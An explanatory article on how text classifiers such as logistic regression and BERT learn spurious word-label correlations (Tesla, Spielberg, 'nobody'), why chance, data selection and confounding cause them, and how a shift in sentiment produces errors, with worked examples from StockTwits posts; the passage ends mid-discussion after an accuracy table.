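# Spurious token correlations in text classifiers and how they degrade predictions when the word-label relationship changes

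## How a text classifier learns from words

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into a fixed set of classes. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, websites use them to find abusive comments, and investors use them to judge whether a post about a company is optimistic or pessimistic, a task called sentiment analysis. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already sorted. They learn which words went with each class in those examples, including some words that have no bearing on the class. A classifier can treat the name of a company, a film director or an ethnic group as evidence for a class because the name appeared mostly in texts of that class. Researchers call this a spurious correlation. It does the most damage when the word later appears mostly in texts of a different class.

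Guo, Hu and Yang (2023) illustrate the problem with the carmaker Tesla in *Predict the Future from the Past?*. Suppose investors are optimistic about the company for a month, so most posts mentioning it are bullish, meaning the writer expects the share price to rise. A classifier trained on that month's posts will treat the word "Tesla" as a sign of bullishness. When investors later become pessimistic and somebody writes that Tesla demand looks weak, the classifier marks the post as bullish because it contains the company's name.

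### From labelled posts to a probability

A text classifier learns from a training set, which is a collection of texts, each with a label giving the class it belongs to. Often people are hired to read the texts and label them. On StockTwits, the social network for investors where Guo and colleagues got their data, users label their own posts as bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall).

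Software then splits each text into tokens, which are words or parts of words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Older and simpler classifiers mostly use whole words as tokens, so they split "Tesla demand looks weak" into four.

The easiest classifier to see inside is logistic regression on a bag of words. The "bag" is a count of each token with the word order thrown away; "Tesla beats Ford" and "Ford beats Tesla" become the same input. Every token *w* in the vocabulary has a weight, or coefficient, written θ_w. Its sign shows which label the token favours and its size shows how strongly. To classify a post, the program multiplies each token's count x_w by its weight, adds the results, and adds a constant *b*, the bias, which is the same for every post:

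$$z = b + \sum_w \theta_w x_w$$

The sum can be any number, positive or negative. The logistic function, also called the sigmoid, squeezes it into a probability:

$$P(\text{bullish}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. In the standard set-up that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe, any text with a probability above 0.5 gets the positive label, here bullish.

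Here is the Tesla post worked by hand, with weights invented for the purpose.

| Item | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bias | – | – | +0.4 |
| tesla | 1 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| demand | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| looks | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| weak | 1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| **sum (z)** | | | **+0.9** |

A sum of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.71, so the classifier outputs "bullish". The company's name expresses no opinion, but removing it lowers the sum to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, which changes the output to "bearish".

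The weights come from training. They start at zero, and the training program goes through the labelled posts, computing a probability for each and comparing it with the label. The penalty for a post, called the cross-entropy loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The post above costs 0.34 if its writer tagged it bullish and 1.24 if the writer tagged it bearish. Training searches for the weights that make the average penalty as small as possible, and it does so in small steps. After each post, the weight of every token changes by

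$$\eta\,(y - p)\,x_w$$

where *y* is 1 for a bullish post and 0 for a bearish one, *p* is the probability of "bullish" that the classifier has just computed, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

All weights start at zero, so *p* is 0.5 for the first training post. If that post reads "Tesla breakout, bullish" and has a bullish label, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight of each token in it by 0.05, so "Tesla" gains as much as "bullish". A bearish post about Tesla would lower the weight of "Tesla" again. The update rule uses the label, the current prediction and the token's count, but not the token's meaning. Over thousands of posts, the two weights can therefore diverge only because the tokens appear in different posts.

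### Spurious and genuine tokens

Two proportions describe that record. The word frequency, p(w), is the share of texts that contain word *w*. In market text, the frequency of a company's name roughly measures how much attention the company is getting. The word-label relationship, p(y|w), is the share of texts containing *w* that have label *y*. If 1,000 of the 10,000 posts in a training month mention Tesla, and 900 of those are bullish, then p(Tesla) is 0.10 and p(bullish|Tesla) is 0.90.

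Whether 0.90 is informative depends on the other posts. If 60% of them are bullish, the name lifts the odds of a bullish label from 1.5 to 1 up to 9 to 1, a sixfold rise. A classifier with "Tesla" as its only token would settle on a weight equal to the logarithm of 6, about 1.8, which is where the figure in the table comes from. If 90% of the other posts were bullish as well, the weight would be zero, however cheerful the Tesla posts looked on their own. (With thousands of tokens the arithmetic is messier, because tokens that appear together share the credit.)

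A spurious token predicts the label in the training data even though its meaning is unrelated to the label, whereas the meaning of a genuine token, such as "bullish" or "bearish", is related to it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes a film-review classifier that learned both kinds. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had large positive weights, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films got good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of an actor known for martial-arts films, had a larger negative weight than "failure".

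They count a correlation as genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in the label. Human annotators made this judgment, and their raw agreement was as high as 96%. The rule is clear enough to start from, although some words are harder to judge than "Spielberg".

It also suggests a test, the counterfactual edit, which changes one property of a text to see whether the prediction changes. Removing "Tesla" from the post above was such an edit. The prediction flipped, although a human reader would call the post bearish with or without the name. A less direct test uses feature importance, which is any score of how much a token contributes to a model's predictions. In logistic regression, the size of a token's weight can serve as this score.

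Spurious tokens are often predictive because of a confounder, a third factor that influences both which words appear in a text and which label it gets. For instance, a jump in Tesla's share price prompts people to post about Tesla and makes them bullish.

### What changes with language models

BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers still use widely for classification, represents each token by a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the original version) instead of giving each word a single weight. Its developers first trained it to fill in missing words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Jurafsky and Martin stress that a token's vector depends on the surrounding text, so "die" gets one vector in a sentence about dice and another in a sentence about death. To turn BERT into a sentiment classifier, a developer adds a small layer, the classifier head, which takes one vector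 representing the whole text and outputs a probability for each label. The developer then fine-tunes the model by training the head, and usually some of the model beneath it, on labelled posts with the same cross-entropy loss as before. Because the effect of "Tesla" can now vary from sentence to sentence, a fine-tuned model could in principle ignore the name where "demand looks weak" is enough to determine the label. Training does not guarantee this, because using any pattern that predicts the labels still lowers the loss, and the name may be such a pattern.

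A large language model can also classify text through prompting. The model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. As Jurafsky and Martin describe, a user can give it a sentence followed by an unfinished statement about the sentence's sentiment, then check whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable continuation. The prompt may include a few solved examples; Guo and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 one positive and one negative. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so a month of bullish Tesla posts can affect its predictions only through the examples in the prompt. This removes one source of spurious correlations, but the model has already absorbed associations from the huge body of text used to train it. The textbook's example is a model that links professors with male pronouns because many sentences in its training text do. A model could absorb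 a bias for or against a company in the same way.

### Scoring the predictions

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is a poor measure when one label dominates. On StockTwits, for example, most posts in every month of Guo and colleagues' data were bullish. If 800 of 1,000 posts are bullish, a useless classifier that labels every post bullish is still 80% accurate.

Researchers therefore usually report F1, which combines two quantities for a given label. Precision is the share of the posts given that label that deserve it. Recall is the share of the posts deserving the label that get it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

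$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so high precision cannot make up for very low recall. A classifier that labels every post bullish has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for the bullish label, which gives an F1 of 0.89. It never finds a bearish post, so its F1 for that label is 0. The average over the two labels is 0.44, a much better measure of its performance than its accuracy of 80%. Papers often report these scores multiplied by 100.

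### Why a random split hides the problem

Any such score needs test data that the classifier did not train on. The usual method is a random split, which shuffles all the labelled texts and sets some aside for testing. A time-ordered split trains on one period and tests on a later one. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a paper on the automatic moderation of online comments, compares the two methods to find out whether random splits overestimate performance on future text.

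If we shuffle the imaginary month of posts and split it in two, about 90% of the Tesla posts in each half will be bullish, so the weight that the classifier learns for "Tesla" from the first half will give mostly right answers in the second. As Wang and Culotta point out, spurious correlations often don't reduce accuracy when the same correlations hold in the training and test data. But a classifier that treats "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review is likely to make errors on reviews of a bad Spielberg film.

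According to Guo and colleagues, financial research long relied on random splits. They instead scored each model twice, in-sample on held-out posts from the latest month in the training data and out-of-sample on posts from the month after. "In-sample" here means unseen posts from the same period, although statisticians often use it for the data a model was fitted to. The performance drop, ΔF1, is the in-sample F1 minus the out-of-sample F1, so a positive value means the model did worse on the later month.

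A drop in accuracy can have several causes. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024) separates changes in how texts relate to labels from changes in the texts alone. If twice as many people post about Tesla but their opinions of it stay the same, p(w), the probability of the word, changes while p(y|w), the probability of the label given the word, does not. If their opinions become more negative, p(y|w) changes, and a weight learned from the old relationship is out of date.

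Outside finance, the choice between a random and a time-ordered split can greatly change a classifier's measured performance, but on some datasets it makes little difference. *It's about Time* (2023) reports on classifiers that detect rumours on social media. On one dataset, the classifier got 63 of 148 test posts wrong with a time-ordered split and 12 with a random one. On a larger dataset, it got 99 of 933 wrong with a time-ordered split and 65 with a random one. *Examining Temporalities on Stance Detection towards COVID-19 Vaccination* (2023) compares the splits on five collections of tweets about vaccines. On one, the score fell from 85.1 with a random split to 79.3 with a time-ordered one. On another, it fell by about two points. On the other three, the scores differed by less than one point, and the time-ordered split gave the higher score on one of them.

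Stale word-label relationships do not account for the whole of such a gap. In the vaccine tweets, random splitting had placed similar or identical tweets in both the training and the test set, which makes the test easier for reasons unrelated to any company or director. It had also given the classifier training examples on topics that emerged only late in the period. A time-ordered split removes all of these advantages at once, so the difference in score does not show how much each one contributed.

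Even a random test set contains some texts in which a spurious token points to the wrong label, such as negative sentences that mention Spielberg or bearish posts that mention Tesla. Wang and Culotta call these texts the minority group. In the imaginary month, only 100 of the 10,000 posts belong to this group, so a classifier could misjudge all of them and lose just one percentage point of accuracy.

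## Why words with no sentiment get large weights

In the imaginary month of posts, 900 of the 1,000 that mention Tesla are bullish, so training gives "Tesla" a large weight. An imbalance like this can arise by chance, as when a rare word happens to appear mostly with one label. It can also arise because the people who assemble a dataset include more texts of one kind than another, or because of a confounder, such as a jump in the share price. The weight looks the same in every case, but the cause matters because collecting more data corrects chance imbalances and does little about the others.

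### Chance

Take a collection in which half the posts are bullish, and a word that has nothing to do with anyone's opinion. Each time the word occurs, the label of the post is like a coin toss. If it occurs in five posts, the chance that all five have the same label is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

Any one word is unlikely to appear under only one label by chance, but vocabularies are large. With two equally common labels, about 625 of every 10,000 words that each occur in five posts will do so. These words are perfect predictors on the training data, while "bullish" is not, because people also write "not bullish" and "everyone is bullish, time to sell".

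If a word appears in five bullish posts and no bearish ones, every increase in its weight lowers the loss a little more, so the data set no upper limit on the weight. It stays finite only because training stops after some number of steps and developers usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. The word's rank among the weights therefore depends a good deal on these settings.

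These coincidences quickly become rarer as words get more common. When labels are evenly split, a word in ten posts has a 1 in 512 chance of appearing under only one label, so about 20 of 10,000 such words will do so. If 80% of posts are bullish, roughly a third of words found in five posts will appear only in bullish posts, which is weak evidence because most posts are bullish anyway. About 3 in 10,000 will appear only in bearish posts, and those look like very strong bearish signals.

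A word can mislead a classifier without having a perfect record. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*, estimated how many words will lean towards a class by at least a chosen amount. In their model there are two equally likely classes, and the words of each text are independent random draws. An uninformative token has the same true probability in both classes. It counts as spurious if, in the data at hand, the logarithm of its frequency in one class exceeds the logarithm of its frequency in the other by more than a threshold γ. (Naive Bayes, an old and simple type of classifier, uses exactly this difference as the token's weight.) The expected number of spurious tokens is

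$$V\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{D}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)$$

Here *V* is the number of uninformative tokens, *p* is an upper limit on the probability of each, and *D* is the dataset size, measured in words in the proof. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A bigger vocabulary raises the number, while more data or more frequent words lower it.

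The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor for very rare words, and it assumes that words are independent draws, which real words are not. It counts only tokens that lean towards one of the two classes, so the total is about double. The proposition gives the formula as the expected number, but the proof shows only that the number is at least this large, and this lower bound is very low. For 10,000 uninformative tokens that occur about 25 times each, the formula gives about 3 that appear more than twice as often in bullish posts as in bearish ones. When the data are split evenly between the classes, however, the variance in the proof is four times the formula's σ², and using that variance in the formula gives about 415. Treating each occurrence as a fair coin toss, and counting tokens with at least 17 of their 25 occurrences in bullish posts, gives about 540.

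With four times as much data, each of those tokens would occur about 100 times, and the estimate of 415 would fall to about 3. More text therefore weakens chance correlations for any given word, though it also adds new rare words with chance correlations of their own. Chance cannot explain the correlation for a name as common as Tesla, since a fair coin would almost never land heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses.

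### Selection

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) show how the way people gather texts can create a correlation between a word and a label where none existed. They assume that the word is uninformative, so half of the texts that contain it are positive. A collector draws texts at random and keeps them all, with one exception. Whenever a text contains the word and has a negative label, the collector discards it with probability *r* and draws again.

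Suppose the word is "amazing" and *r* is 0.8. Of 200 texts that contain it, 100 are positive and all of them stay. Of the 100 negative ones, 80 go and 20 stay. The share of positive texts among the survivors is 100 out of 120, or 0.83. In general,

$$p(y\mid w)=\frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

Gardner and colleagues reach the same result by a slightly longer route, which takes the redrawing into account. Let *f* be the share of all texts that contain the word, and *q* the probability that the next text the collector keeps is a positive one containing it. With probability f/2 the collector draws such a text straight away. With probability fr/2 the collector rejects a negative text and starts over, with the same chance *q* as before. So

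$$q=\frac{f}{2}+\frac{fr}{2}\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{f}{2-fr}$$

The same reasoning gives f(2 − r)/(2 − fr) as the probability that the next text kept contains the word, whatever its label. Dividing *q* by this gives 1/(2 − r), which does not depend on the word frequency *f*, so a given rate of rejection distorts common and rare words equally. Rejection also makes the word rarer. If *r* is 0.8, a word that was in 10% of texts ends up in about 6%.

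A single-token classifier trained on the result would learn these weights, provided that the texts without the word remain evenly split:

| Share of counterexamples rejected (r) | p(positive given the word) | Odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.25 to 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 to 1 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | no counterexamples | no limit |

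More data from the same collector does not help. If the collection contains *n* texts with the word, the share of positive ones has an expected value of 1/(2 − r) whatever *n* is. Only the scatter around that value shrinks. Its standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{(2-r)^2\,n}}$$

(*Competency Problems* prints the variance with an extra square, but the error doesn't affect the argument.) With *r* at 0.5 and 25 texts, the share will usually fall between 0.57 and 0.76. With 2,500 texts it will almost certainly be within two or three percentage points of 0.67, so a larger dataset gives the classifier stronger evidence for the wrong value.

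More data also makes the bias easier to detect. A share of 0.67 in 25 texts could be luck, but the same share in 2,500 texts could not, so large datasets contain more correlations that pass a statistical test. Gardner and colleagues found this in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A random sample of 24% of the data had many fewer detectable correlations between words and labels than the full set. The sample came from the same biased process but was too small to reveal as much of the bias.

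Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of the outcome, not as a claim that anyone builds a dataset by throwing texts away like this. In SNLI, crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair, and they could quickly produce a contradiction by putting "nobody" into it. Hardly any sentences with "nobody" carry another label, as if a collector had rejected nearly all of those that did (an *r* close to 1). Instructions can have a similar effect by priming workers to use particular phrases.

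On StockTwits, selection can occur when users choose whether to tag their posts. Guo and colleagues kept only posts that their writers had tagged as bullish or bearish, 418,893 of them from 2014 to 2016. If opinion on Tesla is evenly split, its fans always tag their posts, and half of its critics don't, then *r* is 0.5 and two thirds of the tagged Tesla posts are bullish. If critics of every company skipped the tag equally often, the bullish share would rise for all companies and the name "Tesla" would gain no weight. It gains weight only if tagging habits around Tesla differ from those elsewhere, which Guo and colleagues did not measure.

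More data can help when it comes from different people. Gardner and colleagues treat a dataset with many contributors as a set of slices, each with its own rejection rates. The contributors' habits tend to cancel out if they are unrelated, but not if everyone shares them, as with social prejudices and the effects of instructions that every worker has read.

### Confounding

Even if a collector kept every text, some words would still appear disproportionately with one label wherever a confounder is present. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give two conditions for this kind of spurious correlation: some factor must be informative about both the text and the label in the training data, and the link between that factor and the label must not be guaranteed to hold elsewhere.

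One example is a classifier that detects a medical condition from the records of several hospitals, which differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write. Suppose 80% of patients at a specialist hospital have the condition, and every record there opens with the same standard sentence. At a general hospital, 20% of patients have the condition, and no record contains the sentence. In the pooled data, 80% of the records with the sentence belong to patients with the condition, so the classifier gives the sentence's words positive weights. Within either hospital, the sentence doesn't help identify which patients have the condition, because either every record contains it or none does.

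Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, reduces the problem to a toy grammar. A grammar of this type is a set of rules for building sentences, each with a probability. Every sentence has three parts: a subject ("the pizza"), a linking phrase ("turned out to be") and a description ("crispy and delicious"). The sentiment depends only on the linking phrase and the description. The subject has no influence on it. But the top rule of the grammar picks the food and the sentiment together, with these probabilities:

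| Food and sentiment | Probability | If α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.45 |
| sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.45 |
| pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.05 |
| sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.05 |

The parameter α lies between −1 and 1 and stands for the taste of the reviewers. Half of all sentences are about pizza, so the share of pizza sentences that are positive is

$$p(\text{positive}\mid\text{pizza})=\frac{(1+\alpha)/4}{1/2}=\frac{1+\alpha}{2}$$

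At α = 0, the word is uninformative. At α = 0.8, 90% of reviews containing it are positive, compared with 10% of those containing "sushi", although neither word expresses an opinion. Among reviewers who prefer sushi, α is negative and both correlations reverse.

A classifier that could correctly combine the linking phrase and the description would not need "pizza" to label a sentence that also contains "delicious". A bag-of-words classifier can't do this because it only adds up word weights. "Isn't" should turn "delicious" into a complaint and "disappointing" into praise, but no single weight for "isn't" can do both. This leaves some uncertainty about the label, which the food word reduces. Short market posts leave even more uncertainty. "Tesla earnings tomorrow" contains no opinion word, but if its writer tagged it bullish, the classifier can attribute that label to only three tokens, one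 of which is the company's name.

In the market, the share price plays the role of α. Suppose Tesla attracts 30 posts a day on each of 20 quiet days, half of them bullish. Then the price jumps, and for five days there are 200 posts a day, 90% of them bullish. In total, 1,200 of 1,600 posts are bullish, or 75%. If the jump had changed opinions without attracting more posts, there would still have been 30 posts a day, and 58% of all posts would have been bullish. The extra posts matter because they increase the proportion of training data that comes from the days when opinion was most one-sided.

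Some evidence from real posts fits this account. For each month from 2014 to 2016, Guo and colleagues compared the share of bullish labels among posts containing "Tesla" with the return on Tesla shares. The rank correlation was 0.459 for Tesla and 0.397 for Apple, where 1 would mean that months with higher returns always had a higher share of bullish posts. These correlations are moderate, cover only 36 months, and don't show whether prices moved opinions, opinions moved prices, or news moved both. In any of these cases, the company's name would get a weight that reflects temporary conditions.

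Cookson, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Market Signals from Social Media*, used millions of posts from several platforms to build daily indexes of sentiment and attention for the market as a whole. They found that people turn optimistic after the market has risen, while high attention predicts negative returns that continue earlier trends. If single companies behave like the whole market, a company may draw attention more often with bad news than with good, and the same process would then give its name a negative weight.

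### Rival definitions of "spurious"

Everyone in this literature would call the weight on "Tesla" spurious. They disagree about "amazing".

Gardner and colleagues consider "amazing" spurious too. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should give information about the label, because context can always overturn what the word suggests through negation, sarcasm or metaphor. They call such a task a competency problem. With two labels, it requires p(y|w) to be exactly one half for every word, and they count any departure from that as a spurious correlation. They concede that exploiting "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews correctly. They are concerned with tests of whether a machine understands language, because a machine can pass a test full of such words without understanding it.

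Eisenstein accepts the point about context but objects to treating all correlations alike. He points out that it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Changing the subject of a sentence usually doesn't change the sentiment, while changing the adjective often reverses it. He defines spurious correlations causally: the word predicts the label, but replacing the word wouldn't change the label. Wang and Culotta use nearly the same test, but it can't be run as an experiment on thousands of words, so they look for natural substitutes. For example, a positive sentence about a film "under the direction of spielberg" closely matches another positive sentence with "kevin" in the same position.

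Eisenstein's grammar also shows how hard the competency standard is to meet. He adds two parameters for negation, β₊ and β₋, which are the shares of positive and negative sentences with a plain linking phrase ("was"). Suppose β₊ is 0.95 and β₋ is 0.90. A favourable adjective then appears in 95% of positive sentences and 10% of negative ones ("wasn't delicious"). The adjective is informative because about 90% of its appearances are in positive sentences. The negated phrase is also informative, since two thirds of its appearances are in negative sentences. Both become uninformative only if β₊ and β₋ are exactly one half, which would mean that people negate half their sentences. People don't write like that, so the correlations can arise even if the people who gathered the data were not biased.

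The word "not" predicts a negative label, but nobody would want a classifier to ignore it. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) analyze such words using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text containing the word and having the label in question would change label if another fitting word replaced it. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text that lacks it and has a different label would produce the label in question. They define a word's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so it is a matter of degree. They call a film title such as "Titanic" irrelevant because both probabilities are close to zero. "Not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, since its effect depends on what it negates.

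Applied to four words from market posts, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Word | Gardner and colleagues | Eisenstein; Wang and Culotta | Joshi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | spurious | spurious | irrelevant |
| amazing | spurious | genuine | close to sufficient |
| not | spurious | genuine | necessary, not sufficient |
| squeeze | spurious | depends on the phrase | sometimes necessary, not sufficient |

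"Squeeze" was among the 30 words with the largest weights in a logistic regression that Guo and colleagues fitted to their posts. It looks as neutral to an outsider as "paper" or "release", which were also on the list, but to a trader it suggests a short squeeze. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the price rises instead, they may have to buy quickly, which pushes it even higher. Replacing "squeeze" with "report" in "short squeeze coming" therefore removes the bullish message. But the same word is part of a bearish message in "margin squeeze", which means that a company's profits are shrinking. Deciding whether "squeeze" is spurious thus requires knowledge of the market as well as of English, which supports Eisenstein's argument that no definition of spuriousness works without knowledge of the field. Wang and Culotta had a milder version of this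 problem when their two annotators disagreed, mostly because of slang or abbreviations.

The judgment that "Tesla" is irrelevant also has exceptions. Replacing "Tesla" with the name of a failed carmaker changes the meaning of "Volkswagen is the next Tesla". Joshi and colleagues give a similar exception for "Titanic", in a sentence that says another film is on a similar level. Because of such exceptions, they average over contexts, so a name remains irrelevant as long as these comparisons are rare.

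### The limits of balancing

The definitions lead to different advice about training data. If every single-word correlation is spurious, the obvious response is to balance the data by adding or removing texts until each word appears equally often under each label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this cannot succeed. Its example is a training set of four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each of the four words occurs once under each label. A classifier can still get every text right by memorising word pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive, because the text contains "very good", and it can only guess at "good" on its own.

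Balancing the word pairs as well would leave nothing to learn in this tiny set, because each text is a single pair and would have to appear once with each label. The same happens in any dataset if the balancing extends to combinations as long as its longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing would remove every spurious correlation and still preserve enough to learn from.

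This is less discouraging for a word like "Tesla", which has no sentiment. Joshi and colleagues tested how balancing affects an irrelevant feature and a necessary one, using the sentence-pair task and RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT. The irrelevant feature was a pair of exclamation marks that they had added to the data, and the necessary one was a high overlap of words between the two sentences. For each feature, they balanced the labels, trained the model only on pairs with the feature or only on pairs without it, and tested it on both kinds. Performance was about the same on both kinds for the exclamation marks but varied widely for word overlap. A model trained on high-overlap pairs did badly on low-overlap ones, although overlap had not predicted the label in its training data.

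They attribute the gap to the different skills the pairs require. Many high-overlap pairs only require recognising that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while a low-overlap pair may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. Treating a name and "not" as the same problem hides the fact that balancing can break the name's link to a label but cannot teach a model how "not" works.

### Names that carry temporary information

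Schwartz and Stanovsky's second objection to balancing, which applies directly to company names, is that removing a correlation from a dataset would prevent a model from learning useful default knowledge. Readers constantly use such knowledge to fill gaps in a text. Asked who the president of the United States is, a person in 2022 would say Joe Biden. The answer would be different in a conversation about 2019 or the first season of the television drama *The West Wing*, but the default is still worth knowing.

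In a month when 90% of tagged posts about Tesla are bullish, a person who follows the market would guess that the writer of "Tesla earnings tomorrow" is bullish, and would usually be right. The name is informative, and a classifier that ignored it would make more mistakes that month. It therefore seems wrong to call this correlation an artefact like the one for "nobody" in SNLI.

The result of the replacement test depends on what is held fixed. If the writer's opinion stays the same, swapping "Tesla" for "Ford" doesn't change the label. If only the writer stays the same, the label may change, because a person can like one carmaker and dislike another. Eisenstein touches on this ambiguity when he discusses the direction of causation. Sometimes an annotator reads a text and labels it. In other cases the writer has the label in mind first and writes the text to match, which is closer to what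 happens on StockTwits. The test then involves changing the label and seeing which words change. A writer whose opinion of Tesla worsens will replace "strong" with "weak" but keep writing "Tesla", so the name still counts as spurious.

The two conditions of Feder and colleagues show more directly that "Tesla" is spurious, because the mood around the company influences both the posts and the labels, and that mood may not last. They add that a word isn't spurious just because its weight can change. "Boring" may count for more in reviews of books than in reviews of kitchen appliances, but it directly affects the label in both. A name can also acquire a meaning that directly affects the label, though Tesla's good month has not given "Tesla" one. "The next Enron", for example, has been an accusation since an accounting fraud destroyed the energy company Enron in 2001.

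The name can therefore be both informative and spurious, and the practical problem is how a classifier uses it. A person relying on a default knows that it is a guess, but a classifier can give it near-certain probability. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a fine-tuned RoBERTa model a film review whose writer was greatly surprised that the film "turned out different" but did not indicate whether the surprise was pleasant. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of measuring feature importance each ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. Schwartz and Stanovsky would prefer models that decline to answer in such cases or ask for more information. A logistic regression has no such option and adds the full weight of "Tesla" to the score of every post that mentions the company.

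## How a changed word-label relationship produces errors

When sentiment about Tesla reverses, the weight the classifier learned for "Tesla" from earlier posts shifts the score of every post about the company by the same amount in the wrong direction. Whether this shift changes the predicted label depends on what else the post contains.

### "Tesla dump" before and after

Suppose that half of all posts are bullish. In the training month, 80% of the posts with "Tesla" are bullish, and so are 30% of the posts with "dump". Suppose also that the words are independent given the label: bullish posts about Tesla contain "dump" as often as other bullish posts do, and the same goes for bearish posts. If the classifier looks only at the words that are present, the bias is zero and the best weight for each word is the logarithm of its odds:

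$$\theta_{\text{tesla}}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4=1.39,\qquad \theta_{\text{dump}}=\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7}=-0.85$$

The post "Tesla dump" therefore gets a sum of 0.54 and a bullish probability of 63%. Under these assumptions, that probability is correct, since 63% of the training posts with both words are bullish, perhaps because their writers want to buy the dump.

If the share of "Tesla" posts that are bullish falls to 40%, while "dump" keeps its old relationship to the label and half of all posts remain bullish, the right weight for "Tesla" becomes ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The right probability for "Tesla dump" is then 22%, but the old classifier still outputs 63%.

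Its sum is too high by ln 6, or 1.79, for every post that mentions Tesla. The effect on the output varies with the other words:

| Bullish probability from the other words alone | Old classifier | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 7% |
| 30% ("dump") | 63% | 22% |
| 50% (no evidence) | 80% | 40% |
| 70% | 90% | 61% |

The old weight produces the wrong label only when the other words alone would give a bullish probability between 20% and 60%. Posts with strong opinion words keep the right label, although the classifier is now overconfident about the bullish ones. Errors can occur even if the mood stays positive. If 60% of Tesla posts were still bullish, the right probability for "Tesla dump" would be 39%, and the old classifier would still mislabel it.

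Real words violate naive Bayes's independence assumption. If every post with "Tesla" also contains the ticker symbol TSLA, logistic regression can split the log-odds weight of 1.39 between the two tokens, so their combined effect stays the same. Naive Bayes gives each token the full 1.39, which raises the predicted probability for a post with no other evidence from 80% to 94%. Other words must then provide even stronger evidence to outweigh the old sentiment toward Tesla.

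Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the probability of a label into three factors. They divide a text into a core *c*, which bears on the label, and an attribute *a*, which does not:

$$p(y\mid c,a)=\frac{p(c\mid y)}{p(c)}\cdot\frac{p(a\mid y,c)}{p(a\mid c)}\cdot p(y)$$

With "dump" as the core and "Tesla" as the attribute, the factors for a bullish label are 0.6, 2.11 and 0.5 in the training month, which multiply to 0.63. After the change, the middle factor falls to 0.74 and the other two stay the same, so the product falls to 0.22. The frequency of "Tesla" does not affect the middle factor, because if posts about the company doubled under both labels, the fraction's numerator and denominator would both double.

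### Attention and opinion

*The Social Signal* (Cookson, Lu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sentiment about a firm from attention to it, which is measured by the number of messages about the firm. Attention is highly correlated across Twitter, StockTwits and Seeking Alpha, a site for investment articles, but sentiment is not. A weight learned for the word "Tesla" on one platform could therefore be wrong on another on the same day, even if both have the same number of messages about the company.

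Although the word frequency p(w) does not affect the right answer for a single post, it does affect how many posts a wrong weight can spoil. Suppose that the name alone decides the output for 10% of posts, and that the classifier gets 85% of the rest right. As long as 80% of the name-only posts are bullish, total accuracy is

$$0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.85=84.5\%$$

The table gives the total for each combination of mood and attention:

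| Name-only posts that are bullish | Name decides 10% of posts | Name decides 25% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84.5% | 83.75% |
| 40% | 80.5% | 73.75% |

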